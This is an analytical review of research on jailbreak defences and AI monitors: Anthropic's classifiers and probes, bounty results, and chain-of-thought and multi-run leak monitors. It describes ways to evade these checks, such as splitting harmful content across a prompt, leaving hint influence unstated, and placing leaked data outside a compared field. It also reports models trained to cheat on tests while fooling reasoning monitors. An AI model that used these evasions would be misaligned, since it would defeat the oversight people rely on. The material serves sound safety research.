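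Anthropic built both systems to stop universal jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) define these as prompting approaches that reliably get past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a domain and produce highly detailed answers. Their main concern is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A person without training would need help with many steps in making such a weapon and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a jailbreak that works on one question is of limited use. An attacker may reword the approach for each question, so this sense of "universal" is looser than the one that applies to Zou and colleagues' fixed suffixes.

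### The 2025 design

The input classifier reads the whole prompt. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it, without the prompt, and estimates after each token how likely the full answer is to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. Either classifier alone can block an exchange, so a jailbreak must pass both and overcome the model's training to refuse.

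Both classifiers are language models that Anthropic trained on synthetic examples. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about permitted and restricted content, and had a model without safety training generate prompts and answers containing both kinds of content. They then varied these examples by translating and paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques.

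Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for one strategy that worked on ten forbidden questions. They estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours trying, with a 90% interval of roughly 3,200 to 7,400. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. One report seemed to succeed, but this was because a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

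The prototype refused too many harmless questions for everyday use. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an improved version that cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. The new version added 23.7% to computing costs and raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

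In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. For five days nobody got answers to all eight questions, and then four participants did. Anthropic judged one of their four jailbreaks universal and another borderline, because the participant who found it had to supply parts of one answer and rework the approach for other questions. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, which is help a real attacker would lack. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have updated them in real use.

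### What neither classifier receives

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed. Attackers could split harmful content across parts of a long prompt so that each part looked harmless. They could also get the model to write answers whose meaning depended on the prompt, so that the answer alone looked harmless.

When content is split across a prompt, the input classifier receives all of it but fails to put the parts together, so the problem isn't really partial reading. Xu's monitors similarly missed a leaked value that was in their input.

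Separate classifiers cannot catch a violation that arises only from the combination of a prompt and an answer, unless they also block harmless exchanges. Suppose a prompt *p* is harmless when the model gives some other answer *a*′, and an answer *a* is harmless after some other prompt *p*′, but *p* followed by *a* is a violation. To let both harmless exchanges through, the input classifier must accept *p* and the output classifier must accept *a*, so the system also accepts *p* followed by *a*. No training can prevent this, because neither classifier ever receives the combination. Together the two classifiers read everything, but the violation looks harmless within each part, like record D in the three-check example.

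The designer can avoid this only by flagging one of the harmless exchanges. Sharma and colleagues partly took this option in 2025, when they trained the input classifier to block prompts that try to make the answer unreadable without the prompt. The derivation doesn't show how often such combinations occur, or how hard they are to find once the input classifier is trained to detect attempts to set them up.

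These attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tried two of them on Claude Opus 4 with a set of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The gap worries the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less. Neither attack used prompt-dependent answers, so the figures don't show how much those would affect accuracy.

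### Reading the exchange together

The replacement, called an exchange classifier, first reads the prompt alone. It then reads the answer in small batches as the model writes it, with the prompt still in view, so it can judge the same answer differently depending on the prompt. It may also help detect content that has been split into parts, because the model's answer often reassembles the parts in a recognizable form.

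Cunningham and colleagues compared the two designs by counting "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the older design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, so the rate per query was a little over twice as high for the older design. Four of the 13 attacks worked on all eight questions, and testers reported that these took 27 hours to find on average. One attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

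With so few events, luck could easily explain the difference. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, or 24.5%. If both systems were equally easy to break per query, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have a 24.5% chance of belonging to the exchange classifier, and the expected number would be 3.7. The probability of two or fewer is

0.755¹⁵ + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755¹⁴ + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755¹³ ≈ 0.25.

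So a result at least this favorable to the exchange classifier would occur about one time in four even if that classifier were no better. An exact 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.5 to 19. Even these figures overstate the evidence, because they are calculated as if queries were independent, and one tester may send thousands of queries to refine a single attack.

Equal testing might not have shown whether the exchange classifier was less vulnerable. At the same rate, 695,000 queries to it would have turned up about six vulnerabilities, compared with 13 for the older design. If the two designs were equally vulnerable, a gap at least that large in the exchange classifier's favor would still occur by chance about 8% of the time. Attacks that worked on all eight questions were found at similar rates, 5.8 per million queries for the older design and 4.4 for the exchange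 classifier. The 100-hour figure is a single self-reported time.

The systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the older one and Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little, because earlier work found that the classifiers mostly determine how robust the whole system is. The size of the model that reads the answers is a more serious difference. The older system used a model smaller than Claude Haiku 3.5, while the exchange classifier is a version of Haiku 3.5. The model reading the answers was therefore more capable, in addition to having access to the prompt. Its larger size is also why the exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run.

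The researchers set both systems to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, so the exchange classifier didn't gain by flagging more of them. They also gave it no special training and simply ran their ordinary input classifier on the answer as well as the prompt.

A cleaner experiment would run the same recorded attacks through one classifier twice, with and without the prompt. For now, the derivation is a stronger argument than the counts for reading the prompt and answer together, and testers found working attacks of the kind the derivation predicts.

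### A cheap reader decides what the stronger one reads

To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade. A small classifier, which uses about a third as much compute as the main one, reads every exchange and sends the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to the stronger classifier. Only the stronger classifier can refuse, so a false alarm at the first stage doesn't affect the user. The researchers could therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal collections.

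The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. A factor of 3 came from a newer, more efficient main classifier, and the remaining factor of about 1.8 came from the cascade itself.

The 2025 pair blocked an exchange if either classifier flagged it, but a cascade blocks one only if both stages flag it. An attack that fools the small classifier never reaches the strong one, even if the strong one would easily catch it. Anthropic's monitor for coding agents has the same structure, and its second stage also increased misses. The strong classifier in a cascade in effect checks only part of the traffic, and the attacker has some influence over which part.

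### Probes that read activations

In the final version, the first stage doesn't read text at all. It is a linear probe, a small formula that takes the activations the guarded model has already computed and turns them into a score. If **x**ₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, from all layers of the model, the score is

*z*ₜ = **w**·**x**ₜ + *b*,

where training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b*.

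Each label in the training data applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token, including the harmless beginning of an answer that turns harmful later. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful, so that it could score a harmless beginning as harmless without penalty. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token would not get an entire answer flagged as harmful.

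The probe adds almost no computation because the model computes the activations anyway. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, it needs an estimated 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The best probe missed about 1.4% of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, and probes that used fewer layers did worse. Its miss rate almost matched that of a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless science questions.

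This is an additive score, like a spam filter's, but an attacker can't add to the activations directly. They can only write text, which affects the activations through the whole model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that this makes a probe much harder to fool than the model's final output. The studies that found harm signals surviving inside jailbroken models support this argument. But adversarial suffixes can push activations away from the refusal direction, so text can change scores of this kind, and an attacker who could see the probe's score could use it to search for text that lowers the score.

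The probe also makes different mistakes from the classifiers that read text. On the recorded attacks, two text classifiers' scores were more closely correlated with each other than with the probe's. Combining the probe with a text classifier worked better than using either alone, while combining two text classifiers helped only modestly. An attack that fools one text classifier is likely to fool another with the same training, so the second adds little protection against universal inputs.

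In the production system, the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic. The final score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the text classifier's. Because the two scores are added, an attack with a high probe score can still pass if its text classifier score is low enough.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that worked on all eight questions | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Share of real queries refused |
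|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | none reported | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 1 in 198,000 | none reported | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The fall in added computing is the clearest result in the table. Anthropic estimates that the production system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. The fall in refusals is smaller when measured against Anthropic's later version of the older design. That version refused 0.073% of queries, and the production system refuses 0.05%, a drop of about a third. Anthropic reports a drop of 87% because it compares the production system with the 2025 paper, where the rate was 0.38%. The production system refuses slightly more queries than either of the two systems before it.

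Testers spent 1,736 hours on the production system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. None of their attacks worked on all eight questions. But at the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced only about one such attack on average, and would have produced none about a third of the time by chance.

Together, the three newer systems, which all read prompt and answer together, had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000. If the underlying rates were equal, the one-sided probability of a gap at least this large would be about 0.045. Pooling the systems gives better evidence that the defenses improved but weaker evidence about why, because the last two systems also had newer classifiers, and their testers faced four new questions and a different scale of rewards.

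### How strong the defenses are now

A bounty measures only what its participants can do. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

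Attackers can break less well-defended models without this much effort. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a study for the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues compared models from four developers in July 2026. They combined 67 known techniques into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 chosen at random and 500 by an experienced tester. The test had 72 questions in each of five threat domains: biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. The researchers called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the questions in one domain. To save money, they first tried each attack on a few questions and dropped any attack that failed on more than half of them.

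| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The lower bound of $14,000 comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The costs assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for ranking models than for estimating what an attacker would pay. More than three quarters of the expert attacks were universal against Grok 4.5, so an experienced attacker would probably need only one or two tries.

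The zeros are less informative. No successes in 1,000 random attacks is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%, so some 300,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations could still work. The automatic evaluation also missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks in a hand-checked sample, although correcting for this would hardly change the ranking. Most importantly, Timm and colleagues left out every method that adapts to the target's responses, including the AI Security Institute's.

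People who can adapt get further. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that testers at the AI Security Institute needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. That is still slow by past standards. For certain kinds of request, the institute found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart.

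FAR.AI's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading prompts and answers together. According to SC Media, Fable 5 uses the two-stage design, a check of activations followed by a classifier. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI has also used a first filter that takes little compute, which looks for sensitive topics instead of jailbreaks. Both of the models that held up therefore come from developers with layered defenses, but the four developers surely differ in many other ways. Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring a model's reasoning and activations as well as its text, and using filters that take the earlier conversation into account.

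Protection also depends on the subject, so a model with no known universal jailbreak in one domain may have many in another. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of expert attacks that were universal for biology fell from 10 to zero, while the numbers in the other four domains stayed similar or rose. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker describes a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects.

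### Small bypasses and safety margins

The difference between a narrow jailbreak and a universal one mattered a great deal for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Days after the model's release, Amazon researchers reported a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for over two weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass exposed no special ability, since every other model the company tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, though it can point to US government testers who called the safeguards extraordinarily strong. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Also in June, it rejected another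 person's claim to have jailbroken the model, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

Anthropic's defense relies on what it calls a safety margin. It sets the classifiers to block any request that doesn't look clearly safe, including many that are probably harmless. A jailbreak that lowers suspicion scores, as good words do in a spam filter, first lets through the requests that scored just above the threshold. With a wide margin, those requests are mostly harmless, and the dangerous ones stay blocked unless the jailbreak is much stronger. The drawback is that users have more legitimate requests refused.

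To make such disputes easier to settle, Anthropic drafted a five-level scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, from informational to critical. It uses four factors: the jailbreak's breadth, or universality; how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools; how easily someone could turn it into an attack; and how easily they could find it. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the company had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak. This is weaker than claiming that no universal jailbreak exists, because a broad jailbreak could score low on the other three factors.

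### Misuse spread over many requests

An exchange classifier reads the prompt and answer together, but it still decides while the answer is being written and can't take account of what the user asks later. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adds a check after each response, in which Claude rates the safety of the conversation so far. This takes little extra compute because the model has just processed the text. On Claude Fable 5, the check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, which also misses some misuse. A jailbreak that distorts the model's judgment when it answers might also distort its rating, though the check has found large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

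Someone can also split a harmful project across separate conversations, each harmless by itself. To catch this, a monitor must compare requests over time, which is difficult when a customer's contract prevents Anthropic from keeping the records. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system for such customers that entered public beta in November 2026. It looks for misuse across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

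## Monitors that read part of the reasoning or a single run

An exchange classifier reads a prompt and an answer, but many language models also write a chain of thought, reasoning text that comes before the answer and can run to thousands of tokens. Some monitors skip the chain of thought, and others read only part of it. Even a monitor that reads every word checks only one run of the system, and some violations can be detected only by comparing two runs.

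### Reading the answer without the reasoning

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) measured how much the answer leaves out. Young gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of misleading hint. One kind cited a professor's opinion, and another claimed to come from a stolen answer key. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. Young then searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

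| Hint words in the reasoning | Hint words in the answer | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 48 | 0.5% |
| No | No | 1,236 | 11.8% |

The 55.4% is a share of all cases in which the model followed the hint. Among the 9,222 cases where the reasoning mentioned the hint, the answer omitted it in 63.1%. A monitor that searched only the answers would find 32.8% of all cases, and one that searched only the reasoning would find 87.8%. Searching both would find just 48 more cases than searching the reasoning alone. In 11.8% of cases, the hint appeared in neither place.

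The share of cases with hint words only in the reasoning differed widely between models, at 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained a hint word. Models that rarely mentioned the hint most often reasoned at length, gave in to the hint, and then wrote only the option's letter, which leaves an answer-only monitor almost nothing to judge. Less often, they made up a justification. DeepSeek-R1 once supported a hinted answer with a medical explanation that appeared nowhere in its reasoning, which could mislead a monitor.

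Chance matches probably inflate Young's count for the reasoning, because the reasoning is much longer than the answer and some of the search terms, such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", are common in ordinary reasoning. The word search also misses paraphrases. Some models would have chosen the same wrong answer without a hint, and those cases may account for part of the 11.8%. About 6.5% of responses hit a length limit that may have cut off the answer, but Young estimates that this changes the overall rates by at most about 3 percentage points.

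*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) also found that monitors did much worse when they saw only the final answer than when they saw the reasoning or the full record. Looped models pass text through the same layers several times. In several examples, more passes led to shorter answers that no longer explained how a cue in the prompt had affected them, even though the prompt asked for a brief explanation.

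A monitor that reads only the reasoning can do just as badly when the violation is in the output. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained a small model to pass programming tests while evading a monitor that read only its reasoning. For one task, the model's reasoning gave the correct general formula, but its short program simply returned the expected results for the two test inputs, which anyone reading the program could have spotted. The monitor caught 1.4% of this kind of cheating.

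### How much of the reasoning a monitor needs

A partial monitor might read the opening of the reasoning, its ending, a random sample or a summary. The opening is especially useful because a monitor that detects a problem there can stop the model before it writes a harmful answer.

*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) varied the share of the reasoning available to a monitor that predicted whether the final response to a harmful request would be safe. The monitor's F1 score for recognizing safe responses rose roughly linearly from 50 with none of the reasoning to between 75 and 80 with all of it.

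But this monitor was a linear probe on the model's activations, which may contain information missing from its written reasoning, so the result doesn't show how well a text-based monitor would do with half the text. With the full reasoning, text-based monitors did worse than the probe. On one benchmark, the probe scored 69.1 and a text classifier scored 51.8. The classifier scored almost the same, 51.3, when it judged each paragraph separately and flagged the reasoning if any paragraph looked harmful, so it evidently gained little from seeing the paragraphs together.

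Seven graduate students also did worse than the probe on a set of 60 examples. Those who had studied 100 labeled examples beforehand did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they had learned to rely on irrelevant features such as length.

Anwar and colleagues tested monitors that read the text of only the opening of a model's reasoning. They cut the reasoning at the end of each sentence, had the model continue from there, and asked the monitor to predict whether the continuation would be safe. Across all the cuts on one benchmark, a monitor based on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had a balanced accuracy of 63.8%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe cases, so guessing gives 50%. The experiment can't isolate the effect of reading more, because each opening had its own continuation, so a longer opening also changed what the monitor had to predict.

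In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a monitor reads the opening of a model's reasoning and either names the answer the model has settled on or replies that it can't tell. This addresses how early a model settles on an answer, which also matters for a monitor that reads only the ending. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used models' internal states to estimate when they had settled on an answer. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, this estimate agreed with whether the answer had appeared in the text on only 61.9% of reasoning steps. In 58% of the detected mismatches, the estimate had stopped changing while the model kept writing. Replacing the text of such steps left accuracy almost unchanged.

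A monitor that reads only the ending may therefore be reading text that did not affect the decision. That text could still reveal something, since people also explain decisions after making them. The questions were ordinary reasoning problems with no violations to catch, so the study doesn't measure how much an ending-only monitor would miss.

When models solve hard problems, their full reasoning usually contains every step needed to reach the answer. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had a language model grade this completeness, and five models scored between 95% and 99% of the maximum. Deleting random paragraphs or the most important step lowered the grade, as it should, but the grade doesn't measure whether a monitor would detect a violation.

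Developers can also shorten the reasoning by training a model to write less. When Anwar and colleagues did this to GPT-OSS-120B, a combined score for completeness and readability fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on a set of science questions. A second stage of training, which rewarded reasoning that made the model's output easier to predict, recovered 56% of the lost score and kept 80% of the reduction in length.

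In their programming experiment, the content of the reasoning mattered more than its length. The second stage of training raised the share of cheating the monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%, and raised false alarms from 2.9% to 3.9%. A model they rewarded only for writing more produced reasoning of about the same length, but the monitor caught just 3.9% of its cheating.

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI define monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict a chosen property of an agent's actions. Anwar and colleagues cite their work among studies that compared monitoring with and without access to the reasoning and found that access often made monitoring substantially better.

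None of the experiments described here isolates the effect of how much text a monitor reads. A cleaner test would take complete records with known outcomes and have the same monitor judge each one separately from its first tenth, its last tenth, a random tenth, a summary as long as one of those excerpts, and the full text.

### Influences that the reasoning never mentions

Reading all the reasoning doesn't help a monitor detect an influence that the reasoning leaves out. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) used difficult medical diagnoses to test whether a model reveals what drives its answer when it can't reach that answer without reasoning.

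They compared how often a model gave the correct diagnosis when the prompt included a certain fact about the patient (*p*₁) and when it did not (*p*₀). The fraction

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

is a minimum estimate of the share of correct answers that the fact influenced. If a model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, the fact influenced at least 20% of the correct answers. Unlike Young's count, this method subtracts the answers that the model would have given anyway.

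The researchers counted the reasoning as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without it. Among answers that required reasoning by this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% and a clinical attribute at least 24%, but the reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. Using a patient's sex in a diagnosis is usually legitimate, so these were not violations. The result shows only that necessary reasoning can omit something that affects the answer. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work better when a behavior requires many consecutive reasoning steps about the monitored property.

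Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, give a mathematical limit on how much reading the reasoning can improve a monitor's accuracy. Let *I* be the amount by which the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the monitored property once the prompt is known (their conditional mutual information). Reading the reasoning as well as the prompt raises an ideal monitor's accuracy by between 0 and √(2*I*). If *I* is 0.02 nats, the gain is at most √0.04 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points.

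The full reasoning contains at least as much information as any part of it, so an ideal monitor never does worse by reading more. Real monitors can do worse, because they may misunderstand what the reasoning implies about the output or misjudge the output itself.

### When the reasoning persuades the monitor

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found cases in which a small monitor's judgment was correct before it read the model's reasoning and wrong afterward. They trained Llama 3 8B toward behavior such as complying with harmful requests or always preferring a delayed reward, then gave the trained model written principles that required the opposite. As training progressed, the model broke the principles more often and wrote more reasoning that appeared to justify doing so. In one case, it wrote that a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused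 would help combat racism.

The monitor was the original Llama 3 8B. It judged whether each answer followed the principles, first without the reasoning and then with it. Howe and Carroll counted the violations it caught the first time but approved the second time. The number rose during training in all five settings. When they used the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the monitor, the reasoning changed a correct verdict to a wrong one in at most 2 of about 60 cases, with no upward trend.

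This count includes only cases where the reasoning did harm. The reasoning may also have helped the small monitor catch other violations, so the count doesn't show that the monitor's overall accuracy fell. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once. Still, their finding supports Anthropic's decision to hide its coding agent's prose from the classifier.

A stronger monitor is an obvious remedy, but it costs more to run on everything. A cascade, in which a small monitor passes suspicious cases to a stronger one, would cost less. However, Howe and Carroll point out that a small monitor that accepts the justification is unlikely to pass the case on.

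### The ceiling on judging a single run

Even a complete transcript of one run can lack the evidence a monitor needs. Suppose an assistant serves many customers, and one of them asks for the delivery address on their account. The assistant replies with a plausible address. If it belongs to another customer, the reply is a leak, but the transcript doesn't show whose address it is. A second run with the other customer's data changed could show this. If the reply changes too, the assistant must be using those data.

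Computer scientists call "the reply does not depend on another customer's data" a 2-safety hyperproperty because showing a violation takes two runs. Detecting sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, similarly requires knowing what the assistant would have told a user with the opposite opinion.

The proof about identical views covers only clean and violating records that look exactly alike. Xu generalizes it to records that differ to some degree. Let *P*₀ and *P*₁ be the probability distributions of records from clean and violating runs, respectively. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that *P*₀ and *P*₁ assign to the same set of records. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same record.

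Let *A* be the set of records that a monitor accepts. It correctly accepts a share *P*₀(*A*) of clean records and correctly flags a share 1 − *P*₁(*A*) of violating ones. Its balanced accuracy is the average of the two:

½[*P*₀(*A*) + 1 − *P*₁(*A*)] = ½ + ½[*P*₀(*A*) − *P*₁(*A*)] ≤ ½ + ½TV.

The last step holds because TV is defined as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set. Randomizing doesn't help, because a randomizing monitor's balanced accuracy is an average of the balanced accuracies of monitors that don't randomize.

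Suppose every record is one of three kinds.

| Kind of record | Probability if clean | Probability if violating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reply | 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| Long reply | 0.4 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| Reply with an odd detail | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

The set with the largest difference contains the short and long replies, which have a combined probability of 0.9 for clean runs and 0.5 for violating ones. The distance is therefore 0.4, and the ceiling for a monitor that sees only one of these records is ½ + ½ × 0.4 = 70%. A monitor reaches this ceiling by accepting short and long replies and flagging the third kind, which accepts 90% of clean records and catches 50% of violations.

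To reach the ceiling, a monitor needs information about which records are more likely to come from a violation. Xu showed this with leaks that always had the same value, one as plausible as the other possible values. The distance was 1 and the ceiling 100%, but language models averaged 49.8% because they had no information about which value indicated a leak.

### How far monitors fall below the ceiling

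Xu's main experiment used 40 kinds of personal information, each with four possible values. In the hardest version, the customer's value and the other person's value were assigned at random, so a leaked value looked just like a correct one and the distance was zero. Xu then replaced a chosen share of the leaked values with values of the wrong type, such as a blood group in place of an address. The distance equals that share, so Xu knew the exact ceiling for each version.

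When every leaked value was of the wrong type, the ceiling was 100%, and the 20-line program reached it. The nine language models averaged 60.9%, 39 points below the ceiling, and the best scored 70%. Telling models what to check closed 61% of the gap for the seven models in that test. Xu found no sign that more capable models came closer to the ceiling, but a test of only nine models could have missed a moderate relationship.

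The strongest models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2024 and 2025. They had to give their verdicts in at most 40 tokens, which left almost no room for written reasoning. Newer models that reason before answering would probably do much better when the leaked value is visibly wrong, but they could not exceed the ceiling when the leaked value looks the same as a correct one.

Two language models also missed a flaw in the first version of this benchmark. They approved all 40 pairs of values that Xu had written by hand, even though the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of the 28 pairs that could be compared this way. A monitor could therefore beat guessing by picking that value, without knowing anything about the customer. Correcting the flaw overturned three of Xu's findings, and the results here come from the corrected version.

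### Comparing runs

Xu next tested what monitors need to catch leaks that look like correct answers. Some monitors received a second run of the same request with different data for the other customer. Others received the customer's true value from storage. Half of the tests also included an explicit rule for comparing the values.

| What the monitor received | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
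| One run | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| Two runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One run and the true value | 68.2% | 100.0% |

In the top right cell, the monitor had to predict the second run. Its prediction matched the real run only 1.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing among four values, because the models usually repeated the value they had already seen.

A monitor that compares more runs misses fewer leaks. Suppose the assistant always states the other customer's value, and each run draws that value at random from four possibilities. The monitor misses the leak only if all *k* runs produce the same value, which has probability 4¹⁻ᵏ. With two runs, it misses a quarter of the leaks, so if there are no false alarms, its balanced accuracy is (75% + 100%) / 2 = 87.5%. With four runs, it misses one leak in 64, which gives 99.2%. Monitors that compared only the stated value scored close to these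 predictions, with 88.4% for two runs and 99.3% for four.

A system whose answers naturally vary from run to run is harder to test. If another customer's data change only the probability of an answer, by an amount ε, the number of runs needed to detect the change is proportional to 1/ε². An effect half as large therefore takes four times as many runs to detect.

The method also worked on records from real server software with a known bug that exposed other customers' data. Monitors that saw a single run scored near chance, while those given two runs and the rule scored above 90%. The method was less consistent for sycophancy, averaging 83.9% but ranging from 50% to 100% across models. When Xu lengthened the conversations from 2 turns to 64, two of seven models lost up to 39 points, and the other five held steady or improved.

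### One field or the whole response

A monitor that compares two runs still has to decide which differences matter. Xu tested this with responses that stated the requested information and mentioned another detail in passing. Either the requested information or the other detail could contain a leak.

| What the monitor compared | Leaks caught in the requested field | Leaks caught in the other detail | Clean responses flagged |
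|---|---|---|---|
| Requested field only | 99.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Whole response | 100.0% | 90.4% | 75.7% |

The narrow comparison flagged leaks in the other detail hardly more often than it flagged clean responses. The broad comparison caught most of these leaks, but mainly because it flagged most responses. Its balanced accuracy for these leaks was only 57%. If one response in a thousand contained a leak, it would raise about 756 false alarms for each leak.

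Xu's theory explains why neither choice works well. Suppose a response has *m* parts, a leak is equally likely to be in any one of them, and each part also varies harmlessly between runs with probability *q*. If a monitor compares *s* parts and flags any difference, its balanced accuracy is

½[1 + (*s*/*m*)(1 − *q*)ˢ].

Comparing more parts increases *s*/*m*, the chance of including the leak, but reduces (1 − *q*)ˢ, the chance that no part varies harmlessly. With ten parts and a 20% chance of harmless variation in each, comparing one part gives 54%, four or five gives 58%, and all ten gives 55%. If *q* falls to 1%, comparing all ten gives 95%. Reducing harmless variation therefore helps far more than finding the best number of parts to compare. One way is to compare the facts a response states instead of its wording.

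### Which blind spots one input could exploit

A bare letter is nearly a universal input for a monitor that reads only the answer and looks for improper influence. An honest model and a model that followed a stolen answer key can both write just "B", so the monitor cannot distinguish them on any question where B is the hinted answer. If the monitor requires an explanation, a bare letter no longer works. The model can still make one up, as DeepSeek-R1 did, but it needs a different explanation for each question.

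A monitor that compares only one known field can be evaded by putting leaked data anywhere else in the response. This resembles a universal jailbreak more than a fixed suffix, since the strategy stays the same while the leaked text changes. The leaks in Xu's experiments came from system faults and weren't placed deliberately, but an agent that wanted to pass information to someone could put it outside the field the monitor compares.

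When clean and violating records look alike, a violation can pass without any special input. Leaks then pass as often as clean responses do, and adding text to a leak can't raise that rate, which depends on how lenient the monitor is in general. On cases of this kind, Llama 3.1 8B approved 98% of leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 81% of clean records. An input that usually passes a very lenient monitor isn't necessarily a master key, so a test for universality should also measure how often ordinary violations pass.

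On this evidence, the influences that Bürger and colleagues found and the 11.8% of Young's cases with no hint words anywhere are only missed cases, because neither study looked for an addition that would hide other influences too. The justifications that fooled Howe and Carroll's small monitor were also specific to particular requests. Attaching one successful justification to many unrelated violations would show whether it works more generally.

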